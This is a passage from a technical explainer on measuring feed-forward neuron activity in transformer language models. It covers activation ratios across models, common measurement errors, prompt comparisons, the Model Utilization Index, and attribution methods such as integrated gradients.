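Failed training is a more serious alternative explanation for dead neurons. ReLU has a slope of zero for negative inputs, so a neuron whose pre-activation is negative on every training token receives no error signal and can't recover. In a 1.5-billion-parameter ReLU model, *Stochastic activations* (2025) traced dead neurons to input weight vectors less than a thousandth of the average length, so these neurons are not detectors for rare words.

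The 350-million-parameter OPT model had no dead neurons, although the next smaller and next larger versions did. It applies LayerNorm after each attention and feed-forward part instead of before. The number of concepts in the training text can't explain why only the neighbouring versions had dead neurons, but a difference in how training proceeds could. Measuring the input weights and biases of OPT's dead neurons would help distinguish unused neurons from highly specialised ones.

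### Recent models with ReLU

Some recent models have returned to ReLU or its square, which sets the same neurons to zero. *BitSparse* measured exact zeros in Nemotron-H-8B, a squared-ReLU model that combines feed-forward layers with attention and Mamba, another kind of sequence layer. On about a million tokens of web text, 7.3% of neurons were active on average. Among seven layers listed separately, the share went from 2.8% in layer 1 to 13.5% in layer 27, then fell to 3.8% in layer 47 and rose to 6.4% in layer 51. This pattern is nearly the reverse of T5's, where the middle layers were least active. In a much smaller squared-ReLU model, with 162 million parameters, the share of active neurons fell from about 50% to about 18% during training.

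*Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* compares gated ReLU models trained with and without a penalty on activity. The penalty adds the average absolute value of the products, multiplied by a small coefficient, to the training loss. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model, it reduced the average number of active neurons per layer from 911 of 5,632 (16%) to 29 (0.5%). With the penalty, more than 30% of the neurons became permanently inactive, most of them early in training.

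Although one model had 31 times as many active neurons as the other, the two scored almost the same on seven multiple-choice tests of science and common sense, with averages of 46.4% and 46.2%. The penalised model was slightly worse at predicting text. The similar test scores are strong evidence against using counts of active neurons to compare how much knowledge two models use.

In the penalised model, the first two layers were the least active, and activity peaked within the first half of the network. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* relates this peak to earlier work that placed much of a model's reasoning and knowledge retrieval at similar depths. OPT is least active in its first half and T5 in its middle, so the match is only suggestive, and a peak in activity can't be a general marker of where models retrieve knowledge.

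Deeper versions of the penalised model were again less active. The average number of active neurons per layer fell from 39 in an 8-layer model to 24 in a 38-layer model of the same width. The deeper model also trained on four times as much text, so depth may not be the only cause.

### Smooth and gated models

In Qwen-14B, which has SiLU gates, Mu and colleagues found that 27% to 30% of gate values were above zero, depending on the task and prompt. They describe this as similar to the sparse activity in T5, but the share is about ten times T5's, and the remaining neurons are not at zero.

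Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *How Chain-of-Thought Works?*, applied the same rule to Llama 3.1 70B. On AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra questions, they counted roughly 790,000 to 820,000 active neurons per token across all 80 layers, depending on the prompt. The model has about 2.3 million neurons (28,672 per layer), so between 34% and 36% of them were active.

A model with a smooth activation function can still have a low ratio of active neurons. Bloomz-176B uses GELU without a gate, and Mu and colleagues found only about 4% of its neurons active. Bloomz-176B and Qwen-14B differ in size, training data, gating and activation function, so we can't tell from comparing them why their ratios differ.

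*Stochastic activations* provides a more controlled comparison. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with ReLU throughout had 5.2% of its neurons active, while the same design trained with SiLU and then switched to ReLU for fine-tuning had 20.1% active. The function used for most of training evidently affects how many pre-activations end up positive, even when the final model uses ReLU. The lower ratios of most ReLU models therefore don't show that a SiLU model with a ratio of 25% is unusually active.

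### Reference values

The table gives average shares of neurons active on a single token.

| Model | Source | Activation function | Rule for "active" | Level | Layer trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-Base | Li and colleagues | ReLU | Above 0 | 2.7% | Higher in the first and last few layers |
| ViT-B/16 (images) | Li and colleagues | ReLU | Above 0 | 6.3% | Higher in the first and last few layers |
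| OPT-6.7B | *ReLU Strikes Back*; trend from Voita and colleagues | ReLU | Above 0 | About 3% | Lower in the first half |
| 1.5B model | *Stochastic activations* | ReLU | Not 0 | 5.2% | – |
| 1.5B gated model | *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* | ReLU | Gate not 0 | 16% | – |
| The same, with penalty | *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* | ReLU | Gate not 0 | 0.5% | Lowest in the first two layers, peak in the first half |
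| Nemotron-H-8B | *BitSparse* | Squared ReLU | Not 0 | 7.3% | Highest near the middle of the layers listed |
| Bloomz-176B | Mu and colleagues | GELU | Above 0 | About 4% | Large differences between layers |
| Qwen-14B | Mu and colleagues | SiLU, gated | Gate above 0 | 27–30% | Large differences between layers |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Yang and colleagues | SiLU, gated | Output above 0 | 34–36% | – |
| 1.5B gated model | *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* | SiLU | Gate not 0 | 100% | – |

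The ReLU rows can be compared with each other because "above 0" and "not 0" select the same neurons there. But the 1.5-billion-parameter models trained without a penalty differ threefold (5.2% and 16%), so size and activation function don't determine the level of activity. A model with a higher percentage of active neurons can also have fewer of them. The model at 16% has 911 active neurons per layer, while Nemotron-H-8B, at 7.3%, has about 1,560.

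The figures for Qwen-14B and Llama 3.1 70B are comparable in the same limited way, since both cover tokens the models generated, but on different tasks. Comparing either with a ReLU row shows how many more pre-activations are positive, not how much more of the network contributes to the output. The last row applies the "not 0" rule to SiLU, which counts every neuron as active. The critical sparsity that Szatkowski and colleagues report belongs in a separate table because it measures how many values can be removed without making the model much worse.

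### Readings that suggest a measurement error

If the ratio is very close to 50% in every layer of a trained model, the program may have failed to load the trained weights or recorded the wrong vector. In a gated layer, up values and products both tend to give about 50%, because their signs are arbitrary for each neuron and random starting weights favour neither sign. It helps to check that the recorded vector has as many entries as the layer has neurons (14,336 in Llama 3.1 8B, where the running vector has only 4,096), and that an untrained copy of the model gives about 50% while the trained one does not.

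The range of the values also shows which quantity the program recorded. No value can be below zero after ReLU, below about −0.17 after GELU or below about −0.28 after SiLU, so a "gate value" of −2 must be a pre-activation, an up value or a product.

Activation ratios normally vary from text to text. In Nemotron-H-8B, the average over layers was 7.3%, but it reached 8.2% in the most active of 256 batches, and layer 51 averaged 6.4% but reached 12.1%. A ratio that is identical on every token usually comes from a percentile threshold that fixes it in advance. A constant ratio of 100% probably comes from counting nonzero values in a SiLU or GELU model.

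An unexpectedly high ratio of active neurons in a ReLU model can come from counting pre-activations that are at least zero instead of only those above zero. *Stochastic activations* found many pre-activations that were exactly zero, all of which the wrong comparison would count as active, and links them to dead neurons with almost no input weights. Rounding can make the ratio too low. *BitSparse* warns that squaring a very small positive value can turn it into zero, so counting before squaring is safer.

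A spike on the first token can be an error or a real effect. If a program pads short texts at the start to make them equally long, the first positions may contain padding instead of text. But Voita and colleagues excluded the start-of-text token from their search for token detectors because it accounted for most of many neurons' activity. The penalised ReLU model's high activity on its first few tokens was also real. Plotting the ratio and the mean magnitude by position, with padding removed, helps tell these cases apart. A jump in magnitude on one token with little change in the ratio suggests a massive activation, while a ratio that declines over several tokens is probably a real effect of position.

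## Comparing activity between prompts, tasks and models

It is hard to learn much from a single activation ratio, so most researchers compare several. They run one model with two kinds of prompt, or several models on the same test, and check whether better answers come with more activity or less. Some studies find more and others find less. Researchers have interpreted low activity as focus, and high activity sometimes as effort and sometimes as useful engagement.

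### Translations in the prompt

Mu and colleagues asked Qwen-14B to translate a German sentence into English. When they added human translations of the same sentence into Russian, French, Ukrainian, Italian and Spanish to the prompt, the BLEU score rose from 45.2 to 56.5. Contrary to their expectation, the share of gate values above zero fell slightly, and it fell further as they added more languages.

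The extra translations add both new languages and the judgement of several human translators. To separate their effects, the researchers built prompts with only one of the two. COMET, in the table below, is a learned score of translation quality.

| Added to the German sentence | BLEU | COMET | Activation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 45.5 | 89.6 | Baseline |
| German paraphrases | 40.4 | 89.0 | Higher |
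| The human translations, put back into German | 46.6 | 90.0 | Higher still |
| Machine translations of the German into five languages | 44.9 | 89.6 | Lower |
| Human translations into five languages | 56.3 | 91.1 | Lowest |

The ratio rose with both German-only additions, although one improved the translation and the other made it worse. It fell with both multilingual additions, although the machine translations did not improve the translation. In this experiment, the direction of the change depended on the languages in the prompt rather than the quality of the translation.

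The differences in the ratio were also small. On XNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, adding translations to German questions raised Qwen-14B's accuracy from 78.2% to 80.7% and lowered the ratio from 29.5% to 29.3%, a drop equal to about 27 of the 13,696 neurons in each layer.

Worked examples in the prompt had a similar effect. With five examples, the ratio for German to English fell from 28.7% to 28.5%. When the model translated into French instead, with no examples, the ratio was 27.7%. Changing the output language thus lowered the ratio five times as much as adding the examples did, so even a modest change in the wording of the output might account for the effect of a prompt.

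In some cases, activity and answer quality fell together. In a fine-tuned version of Qwen-14B, adding five examples to the prompt lowered the activation ratio from 28.1% to 27.8% and the COMET score from 89.5 to 89.3. On RTE, which also tests whether one sentence follows from another, Bloomz-176B scored 82.0% with an activation ratio of 4.3% when the prompt included translations. Adding examples to the translations lowered the ratio to 3.9% and the score to 81.2%.

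Mu and colleagues compare the effect of translations to synaptic pruning, in which a maturing brain loses connections it rarely uses. Their evidence is that activity became more concentrated. On RTE, the most used neurons in Bloomz-176B (about 200,000, or 5% of the total) were active more often with translations, and the rest were active less often. The plots rank neurons by how often they are active, so they show this concentration but not whether the same neurons rank highest with and without translations.

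### Chain-of-thought prompts

A chain-of-thought prompt contains worked examples that spell out the reasoning, which leads the model to write out its own steps before answering. Yang and colleagues compared such prompts with standard ones, which had the same kind of examples but gave only the final answers. They used six Llama and Gemma models and nine datasets covering arithmetic, common sense and symbol manipulation. For each token the model wrote, they counted the neurons across all layers that had positive activation values, then averaged these counts over the tokens.

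Chain-of-thought prompts generally lowered the number of active neurons in Llama 3.1 70B. On AQuA, a set of algebra questions, the number fell from about 820,000 to about 790,000, or from 35.7% to 34.4% of the model's neurons. This drop, about 375 neurons per layer, is several times as large as the drops from adding translations.

The layer profiles were less uniform, with the biggest differences in the last third of the layers. In those layers, chain-of-thought prompts lowered activity on tasks with open answers, such as the GSM8K arithmetic problems, and raised it on tasks with a fixed set of answers, such as the multiple-choice AQuA. Total activity on AQuA still fell, so activity must have fallen more in the earlier layers than it rose in the later ones.

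Yang and colleagues suggest that written steps narrow the search when the range of possible answers is large, so the model can use fewer, more relevant neurons. When there are only a few options, the steps may lead the model to evaluate features of every option, which would activate more neurons. They call the first effect a "pruner" and the second an "amplifier". They caution that they observed correlations, and that such findings often suggest causes without establishing them.

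Accuracy improved in both groups. In Llama 3.1 8B, chain-of-thought prompts raised it from 17.7% to 77.7% on GSM8K, where late-layer activity fell, and from 45.8% to 100% on Coin Flip, where it rose. (Coin Flip asks whether a coin is still heads up after several people have flipped it or left it alone.)

A simpler explanation is that the model writes different words under the two prompts. The examples in the standard prompt lead it to write something like "The answer is (b)", while those in the other prompt lead it to write several sentences of reasoning first. One average is therefore taken over a short stock phrase and the other over a paragraph of ordinary text and numbers. The stock phrase also varies less on tasks with fixed answers, where it always ends in an option letter, "yes" or "no", which could contribute to the contrast between the two groups.

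Yang and colleagues avoided this problem when they compared the model's confidence under the two prompts. They looked only at the phrase "answer is …", which appears under both, and found that chain-of-thought prompts gave its tokens higher probabilities. Counting active neurons on that phrase alone would show whether the reasoning changes activity at the answer.

### Noise that raises both activity and accuracy

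Zhu and colleagues found that better answers came with more feed-forward neuron activity. Their method generates an answer from each of several noisy versions of the first token's vector and has the model compare the answers. A search procedure then uses the comparison to choose which vectors to try next. Without examples in the prompt, a Llama 3 8B model scored 79.4% on GSM8K with this method and at most 73.6% with self-consistency, which samples several answers and takes a majority vote.

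The method raised the activation rate by roughly 3–4% in nearly all layers, measured over the first five tokens of 200 sampled answers. Zhu and colleagues take this as a sign that the noise activates more diverse pathways and so helps the model find solutions it would otherwise miss.

But the noise may raise activity just because such vectors never appeared in training, and the accuracy may come mainly from comparing many candidates. To help separate these effects, researchers could measure activity with the same amount of noise but no search, and check whether the more active answers are more often correct.

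The researchers also identified "critical" neurons, whose activity in a single sample correlated most strongly with correct answers, and found that these became more active as the search went on. The search favours answers that the model rates as correct, so neurons that correlate with correctness would tend to become more active even if they did not help produce the answer.

### The Model Utilization Index

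Cao, Ying and colleagues (2025), in *Model Utility Law*, compare whole models. They argue that a test score should come with a measure of how much effort the model needed, just as one might judge a student by both marks and hours of study. Their measure, the **Model Utilization Index** (MUI), is the share of a model's neurons that are important to its answers somewhere in a test set:

1. For every token of a response, score each neuron by how much its output directly raises the model's score for that token.
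2. In every layer, keep the top thousandth of the neurons, or about 14 of the 14,336 in Llama 3.1 8B.
3. Collect all the neurons kept on any response in the test set.
4. Divide their number by the total number of neurons in the model.

A percentile threshold within a layer, such as the one in step 2, keeps the same number of neurons however active the layer is. The index therefore measures how much the top neurons differ between texts.

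Across six test sets combined, Cao and colleagues found that better models had a lower index, and fitted the curve

MUI = −3.534 ln P + 26.049

where P is the accuracy in percent and MUI is also in percent. The curve gives an index of about 12.2% at an accuracy of 50%, and 9.8% at 100%. They call the relation the Utility Law, and suggest that the value at 100% may be a lower limit on how much of itself a model has to use. That value depends on the test, however. Adding questions can only add neurons to the set, so a longer test would give a higher "limit" for the same models.

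Eight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters are a small sample from which to derive a law, especially as they differ in family, training and writing style. Some larger models don't fit the law. Qwen2.5-14B scores higher than Qwen2.5-7B on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge (77.2% against 71.3%), but its index is much higher too (31.1% against 17.7%). Qwen1.5 shows the same pattern, while the 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Vicuna follow the law.

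The rule for selecting neurons matters as well. Cao and colleagues also tried ranking neurons by activation value and by a gradient-based score that estimates each neuron's effect on the prediction. The table shows the results on MMLU in percent.

| Model | Accuracy | MUI, direct effect on the token | MUI, activation value | MUI, gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 45.3 | 27.4 | 15.3 | 13.6 |
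| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 48.2 | 17.6 | 11.2 | 15.4 |
| Qwen1.5-7B-Chat | 58.3 | 21.3 | 13.1 | 10.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 64.4 | 18.0 | 9.1 | 6.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 71.3 | 17.7 | 19.6 | 14.0 |

When activation values determine the ranking, the most accurate of the five models has the highest index instead of the lowest. Cao and colleagues report that the different versions of the index agree well on average, with a rank correlation of 0.92, but acknowledge that the alternatives produce more outliers.

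Longer responses could raise the index, since a union can grow with every token. Cao and colleagues found no significant difference between sets of short and long samples. Two of the eight models write long chains of reasoning, with a limit of 8,192 tokens instead of 1,024, and their index is not unusually high. The selection rule may explain this. Read literally, the formula pools the scores from all tokens of a response before applying the cut, so even a very long response adds at most about 14 neurons per layer.

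The tests of difficulty fit poorly with the idea that the index measures effort, since harder problems should then raise it. On MATH, a set of competition problems graded from 1 to 5 in difficulty, Llama 3.1 8B had a lower index on the hardest problems alone than on an equal number spread over all five levels. More varied questions raised the index. About 600 questions mixing mathematics, code and general topics gave roughly the same index as 1,200 of a single kind.

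*EffiEval* (Wang, Ying and colleagues, 2025), which shares several authors with the original study, uses the index to measure how varied a test is. Its method selects questions one at a time, always taking the one that activates the most neurons not already covered. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a short text, 125 questions were enough to cover 80% of the neurons that the whole test activates. MMLU, which has questions from 57 subjects, needed about 2,080. The selection depends on which model's neurons are measured. MMLU questions selected with Llama 3.1 8B gave almost the same ranking of 17 models as the full test, but those selected with Qwen2.5-7B reproduced that ranking less well than a random selection of the same size.

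### The index during training

The index mostly rose as OLMo-2-7B improved during training, though it should have fallen if the law also held within a single model. Between 0.5 and 3 trillion training tokens, accuracy on MMLU rose from 42.5% to 53.2% and the index from 16.7% to 25.6%. The index fell only in the last trillion tokens, to 24.0%, while accuracy reached 59.2%.

Cao and colleagues have a name for each possible combination:

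| | Index falls | Index rises |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy rises | Evolving | Accumulating |
| Accuracy falls | Collapsing | Coarsening |

They interpret "evolving" as a real gain in ability and "accumulating" as a sign that training has emphasised one skill or is incomplete. The scheme may be a useful description, but no outcome can count against it because it has a category for every one.

Their claim about leaked test questions is easier to check. They predict that training a model on the answers to a test will raise both its score on that test and its index. When they trained three models on leaked answers, the index rose in ten of twelve comparisons on the leaked tests. The exceptions were two Llama models that became more accurate on MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, but had a lower index.

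The researchers also combined accuracy and the index into a single score and used it to rank nine models. This ranking had an average rank correlation of 0.89 with a reference ranking, compared with 0.86 for accuracy alone. But the researchers made the reference ranking by hand, guided by the plot of accuracy against the index, so the small improvement is not independent evidence.

### Choosing among answers by their neurons

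In *Do LLMs Signal When They're Right?*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared neuron activity across a model's answers to the same question. They had Qwen3-4B generate 64 answers to each problem in AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for school students. For each token they kept the 500 neurons with the largest contributions, then collected all the neurons kept anywhere in the answer. Correct answers involved far fewer different neurons than incorrect ones.

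Chen and colleagues found that incorrect answers activated more neurons than correct ones even after the same number of tokens, so answer length alone does not explain the difference. They attribute it to trial and error, in which a failing model keeps switching strategies and each strategy activates new neurons. They also found that correct answers tended to share more neurons with each other.

They used both observations to choose an answer without knowing the solution. One method is to choose the answer with the fewest neurons. Another, called neuron agreement, is to choose the answer that overlaps most with its closest neighbours, where the overlap between two answers is the number of neurons they share divided by the number found in either. The table shows the percentage of chosen answers that were correct for the "thinking" version of Qwen3-4B. GPQA consists of graduate-level science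 questions, and the last three tests are programming tasks.

| Method | AIME 2024 and 2025 | GPQA | HumanEval | LiveCodeBench | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 64 answers | 74.6 | 66.3 | 96.0 | 61.9 | 84.6 |
| Majority vote | 86.7 | 68.2 | – | – | – |
| Neuron agreement | 85.0 | 68.7 | 98.2 | 61.7 | 86.0 |
| Fewest neurons | 85.0 | 66.7 | 92.7 | 58.1 | 83.8 |

Both rules did almost as well as a majority vote on AIME. The gap was 1.7 points, which is one of the 60 problems over the two years. The rules could also be applied after only 32 tokens. Choosing the answer with the fewest active neurons at that point and finishing only that one gave 80.0% on AIME, with about 98% fewer tokens.

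On the programming tasks, however, the answer that activated the fewest neurons was worse than the average answer, and choosing the one that activated the most sometimes worked better. Chen and colleagues suggest this is because code allows many valid solutions and draws on a wider range of knowledge, including languages and libraries. If so, activating many neurons would be a sign of useful knowledge on these tasks, the opposite of what it indicates in mathematics.

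The comparison is still better controlled than most because all 64 answers respond to the same question, so differences in topic or difficulty can't affect the choice between them. But the number of neurons rose with the entropy of the model's predictions, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many next tokens. Chen and colleagues did not test a rule that picks the answer with the lowest entropy, so the neuron count may mostly duplicate information already in the output probabilities. Agreement probably adds more, since answers with similar sets of neurons often had quite different entropies.

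Cao and colleagues found no significant difference in their index between correct and incorrect answers. The way they selected neurons may explain why this differs from Chen and colleagues' result. Their index sharply limits the number of neurons, and when Chen and colleagues kept only the 2,000 strongest contributors over a whole answer, correct and incorrect answers were much harder to tell apart.

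### Focus, effort and engagement

The comparisons above all involve better answers or better models, but activity fell in some and rose in others.

| Comparison | Measure | Activity | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human translations added (Mu and colleagues) | Gates above zero, per token | Lower | More focused activation |
| Chain of thought on GSM8K, late layers (Yang and colleagues) | Positive values, per token | Lower | Selective use of relevant features |
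| Chain of thought on AQuA, late layers (Yang and colleagues) | Positive values, per token | Higher | Evaluation of every option |
| Noise and search (Zhu and colleagues) | Activation rate, first five tokens | Higher | More diverse pathways |
| More accurate models (Cao and colleagues) | Union of top contributors over a test | Lower | Less effort |
| OLMo up to 3 trillion tokens (Cao and colleagues) | Union of top contributors over a test | Higher | Skills still accumulating |
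| Correct answers on AIME (Chen and colleagues) | Union of top contributors over an answer | Lower | Less trial and error |

The **focus** reading is that a good prompt lets the model rely on fewer, well-chosen neurons. Mu and colleagues hold this view, as do Yang and colleagues for tasks with open answers. The **effort** reading of Cao and colleagues also treats low activity as good, but because a capable model needs less activity to reach the same result. The **engagement** reading treats high activity as good because the model is considering more options or using more of the features it needs. Yang and colleagues apply this reading to tasks with fixed answers, and Zhu and colleagues apply it to their noisy vectors. Huang and colleagues hold a similar view, that a high ratio reflects the use of parametric knowledge.

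These interpretations don't strictly contradict each other, partly because they concern different quantities. A prompt could lower the share of neurons active on each token and still increase the number of different neurons that rank among the most active at some point in the answer. But researchers have mostly chosen their interpretation after seeing the result. When answers improve, they describe the model as focused if activity fell and engaged if it rose. An interpretation is testable only if it predicts in advance whether activity will rise or fall.

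### Controls that would separate the readings

Differences in answer length and wording are the easiest to remove, by recording activity on the same answer text after each prompt. In Mu and colleagues' experiment, the ratio fell when the prompt contained translations. If it no longer fell with the answer text held fixed, the original drop came from the words the model generated.

Topic and language need a different kind of control. In the translation experiment, one could add five translations of an unrelated sentence of the same length, which would keep the languages the same but provide no useful information. If the focus reading is correct, the ratio should fall less than it does with the relevant translations. If it falls just as far, the languages alone could explain the effect.

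If neuron activity reflects effort, harder questions should raise it within the same model. A test of this should compare questions with the same topic and similar wording, such as sums with larger numbers or more steps, over equal numbers of tokens. The result on MATH is early evidence against the effort interpretation, but a mixture of difficulty levels may also contain a wider variety of problems than the hardest level alone, which could explain the result.

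The engagement reading predicts that activity will rise and that the additional active neurons will be relevant to the task. These neurons should differ between a question about chemistry and one about law, for example, and they should help the model reach the right answer. A change in the number of active neurons doesn't show whether either is true.

Output confidence may be the most important thing to control for, because translations, written reasoning and correct answers can all make the next token easier to predict. One could group tokens by the entropy of the model's prediction and compare activity only between tokens with similar entropy. If the difference in activity between two prompts then disappeared, the number of active neurons would add little to the information in the output probabilities. The neurons might still matter, since a change in their activity could have made the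 model more confident.

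## Measuring what an active neuron contributes to the answer

A neuron can be very active and still have almost no effect on the answer. Suppose two neurons in the last feed-forward layer are active just before a model answers "Paris". Neuron 1 has the larger activation value, but each unit of activation adds very little to the score of "Paris".

| Neuron | Activation value | Added to the score per unit | Total added |
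|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.50 |

Neuron 2 contributes about 17 times as much to the "Paris" score as neuron 1, with a sixth of the activation. An activation ratio counts the two equally, and a mean absolute activation mostly reflects neuron 1. Output magnitude may not help either, because it ignores direction, and neuron 1 might be raising the score of "London". If a third neuron adds −0.5 to "Paris", it cancels neuron 2, and the three active neurons leave the score almost unchanged.

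To measure contribution, a researcher first has to choose an answer token, then estimate how each neuron changes that token's score or probability.

### Direct contribution

A model scores a token by multiplying the final running vector with that token's row of the output vocabulary matrix, often called the unembedding matrix. The running vector is a sum, so the score splits into one part for each neuron. With w for the token's row and *s* for the number by which the final LayerNorm divides the running vector, neuron *i* adds

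aᵢ · (w · vᵢ) / s

The term w · vᵢ depends only on the weights, so it is the same for every text. In a gated layer, aᵢ has to be the product of the gate's activation and the up-projection's output. Cao and colleagues used a score of this kind to select neurons for their utilization index.

The formula assumes that *s* would be the same without the neuron, and it includes only the neuron's direct effect on the output. An early-layer neuron that matters because it activates a later neuron can have a direct contribution close to zero.

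A positive contribution can also leave the answer less likely, because probabilities depend on how a token's score compares with all the others. Yu and Ananiadou (2023), in *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, illustrate this with a vocabulary of four tokens:

| Added by the neuron | New scores | New probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.03, 0.09, 0.24, 0.64 |
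| 3, 1, 1, 1 | 4, 3, 4, 5 | 0.20, 0.07, 0.20, 0.53 |
| 6, 4, 4, 4 | 7, 6, 7, 8 | 0.20, 0.07, 0.20, 0.53 |
| 6, 2, 2, 2 | 7, 4, 5, 6 | 0.64, 0.03, 0.09, 0.23 |

The second and third rows give the same probabilities, although the neuron adds twice as much to the first token's score in the third row. In the second row, the neuron adds 1 to the fourth token's score, yet that token's probability falls from 0.64 to 0.53. A simple fix is to subtract what the neuron adds to the score of a rival answer, such as "London", from what it adds to the score of "Paris".

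### Change in log probability

Yu and Ananiadou's own measure takes all the rival tokens into account:

1. Take the running vector *r* just before the feed-forward layer adds its output.
2. Multiply *r* by the output vocabulary matrix and compute the answer's probability, as if the model ended there.
3. Add the output of one neuron, aᵢvᵢ, to *r* and compute the probability again.
4. Subtract the first log probability from the second.

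In the second row of the table, the first token scores about +1.81 and the fourth about −0.19, so the sign now matches the change in probability.

Steps 2 and 3 assume that the output matrix can decode a running vector from the middle of the network. This is doubtful in early layers, where Geva and colleagues found almost no match between output vectors and the next word. The measure still leaves out anything that later layers do with the neuron's output.

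Using log probability instead of probability changes which layers seem important. Yu and Ananiadou moved in 60 equal steps from the vector at the start of Llama-7B to the one at the end. The answer's log probability rose fairly steadily over the first 40 steps, while its probability rose mostly over the last 20. Ranking neurons by the increase in probability therefore selected them only from layers 23 to 31, whereas ranking them by the increase in log probability selected them from layers 17 to 31.

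### Gradients

Gradients include the effects that pass through later layers. The gradient of the answer's score with respect to a neuron's activation is the change in the score per unit of activation, for a very small change. **Activation times gradient** multiplies the two:

aᵢ · (gradient at aᵢ)

One backward pass through the model gives the gradients for all neurons. The product of a neuron's activation aᵢ and its gradient equals the effect of removing the neuron only if the score changes linearly between zero and aᵢ. Suppose the score rises one-for-one with the activation up to an activation of 1, then stays level. At an activation of 3, the gradient is zero and so is the product, but removing the neuron would lower the score by 1.

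**Integrated gradients** deals with this by averaging the gradient over the whole range:

1. Set the neuron to zero, then raise it to its actual value in small steps.
2. Compute the gradient at each step.
3. Average the gradients and multiply by the actual activation value.

In the example, the gradient is 1 for a third of the range and 0 for the rest, so the result is 3 × ⅓ = 1, which is correct. Dai and colleagues used this method to find their knowledge neurons.

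Varying one neuron at a time misses neurons that can substitute for each other. If either of two neurons can raise the answer's score to its ceiling alone, each neuron's measured contribution is zero, although removing both would lower the score. The result also depends on the neuron's starting value. Starting from zero measures what the neuron adds compared with being off, while starting from its value on another prompt measures what it contributes to the difference between the two prompts.

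### How linear single neurons are

Zhao, Jiang and Yoshinaga tested the straight-line assumption directly in *Linear Effect of Neuron Activations in Transformer-based Language Models*. They shifted one neuron's activation by up to 10 in either direction, in steps of 0.2, and recorded the probability of the correct answer to a factual question at each step. They used three BERT models and three Llama 2 models, the largest with 70 billion parameters. For the neurons with the largest gradients, the correlation between shift and probability was close to 0.99 within ±2 and weakened over wider ranges.

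Raising a neuron's activation was about as likely to hurt the correct answer as to help it. In Llama2-7B, 46.0% of neurons had a positive effect and 45.9% a negative one. So if a prompt activates more neurons, or activates them more strongly, we can infer almost nothing about whether the answer became more likely. The effects were spread over a very large number of neurons, and no small group accounted for most of the total.

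In Llama2-7B, the slopes that Zhao and colleagues measured had a correlation of only 0.01 with ordinary gradients and 0.67 with integrated gradients. The first figure looks strange, because a gradient is by definition the slope for very small shifts. Reversing the gradient's sign for neurons with positive activations raised the correlation to 0.98, so the mismatch probably comes from a sign convention in the calculation, not from a failure of gradients. Although single neurons have near-linear effects, those effects may not add up when hundreds of neurons change together.

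### Which rankings find neurons that matter

Yu and Ananiadou compared their log-probability measure with seven others. They used questions whose answer was a language, capital, country, colour, number or month, and kept those where the model ranked the right answer in its top ten and above other words of the same kind. This left 1,350 sentences for GPT2-large and 3,141 for Llama-7B. For each sentence, they used each method to pick ten feed-forward neurons, set those ten to zero and ran the model again. A better method should cause a larger drop in the probability of the correct answer. The table shows the average probability of the correct answer, in percent.

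| How the ten neurons were chosen | GPT2-large | Llama-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No neurons removed | 7.1 | 21.5 |
| Increase in log probability | 3.4 | 9.2 |
| Log probability from the neuron's output alone | 3.6 | 10.8 |
| Increase in probability | 3.7 | 10.0 |
| Activation size divided by the answer's rank | 4.0 | 13.0 |
| Answer's rank when the output vector is read as a prediction | 5.8 | 18.1 |
| Length of the output vector | 7.1 | 21.3 |
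| Output magnitude | 8.1 | 22.6 |
| Activation size | 8.6 | 22.9 |

Activation size came last in both models. Removing the ten most active neurons made the correct answer more likely on average, presumably because some of them were raising the probability of other answers. Yu and Ananiadou also report the average log probability and the average of one divided by the answer's rank. Removing the neurons improved both scores in GPT2-large but made them slightly worse in Llama-7B.

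The three lowest-ranked methods are also the only ones that don't use the correct answer, so it isn't surprising that they did worse. But a researcher who counts active neurons doesn't use it either. Yu and Ananiadou acknowledge that leaving out gradient methods limits their comparison.

Their scores also show how much neurons cancel each other out. On questions about languages, the positive scores of Llama-7B's feed-forward neurons added up to 77.4, but the net total over all neurons was 2.5, so negative scores cancelled about 97% of the positive total. For the other kinds of answer, the positive total was 11 to 25 times the net total.

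A neuron that contributes to the answer token may have little to do with the fact being asked about. In *Identifying Query-Relevant Neurons in Large Language Models for Long-Form Texts*, Chen, Dejl and Toni (2025) turned questions into multiple choice so that Llama-2-7B only had to produce a letter. They applied integrated gradients by varying the up value while holding the gate value fixed, so the product of the two scaled in proportion to the up value. Some high-scoring neurons turned out to promote option letters such as "A", or common words such as "the", regardless of the question. The researchers therefore gave less weight to neurons that scored highly on many questions, and removed the ones that recurred most often.

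They then boosted or suppressed the chosen neurons and measured the average change in the correct answer's probability. They divided the change on related questions by the change on unrelated ones, so a ratio of 1 means that the neurons matter no more to their own questions than to others. On school subjects such as biology and physics, the ratio was 1.0 for neurons chosen for high activation and for those chosen by an adapted version of Dai and colleagues' method. Neurons chosen by the full method of Chen and colleagues had a ratio of 4.4 when boosted and 5.6 when suppressed.

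### Value neurons and query neurons

Yu and Ananiadou call neurons that directly raise the answer's probability **value neurons**. They found all the important ones in the later layers. The neurons that activate value neurons are **query neurons**, which may contribute nothing directly to the answer.

To find the query neurons, the researchers use the fact that a value neuron's pre-activation is itself a sum over everything earlier parts of the model have added to the running vector. If neuron *j* in an earlier layer adds aⱼvⱼ, and value neuron *i* has input weights kᵢ, then *j* contributes roughly

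kᵢ · (aⱼvⱼ)

to the pre-activation of *i*. (This leaves out LayerNorm.) The same calculation works for neurons in attention, which Yu and Ananiadou define in a similar way. In their account, feed-forward neurons in the early and middle layers mostly activate value neurons in attention, and these then help to activate the feed-forward value neurons near the end.

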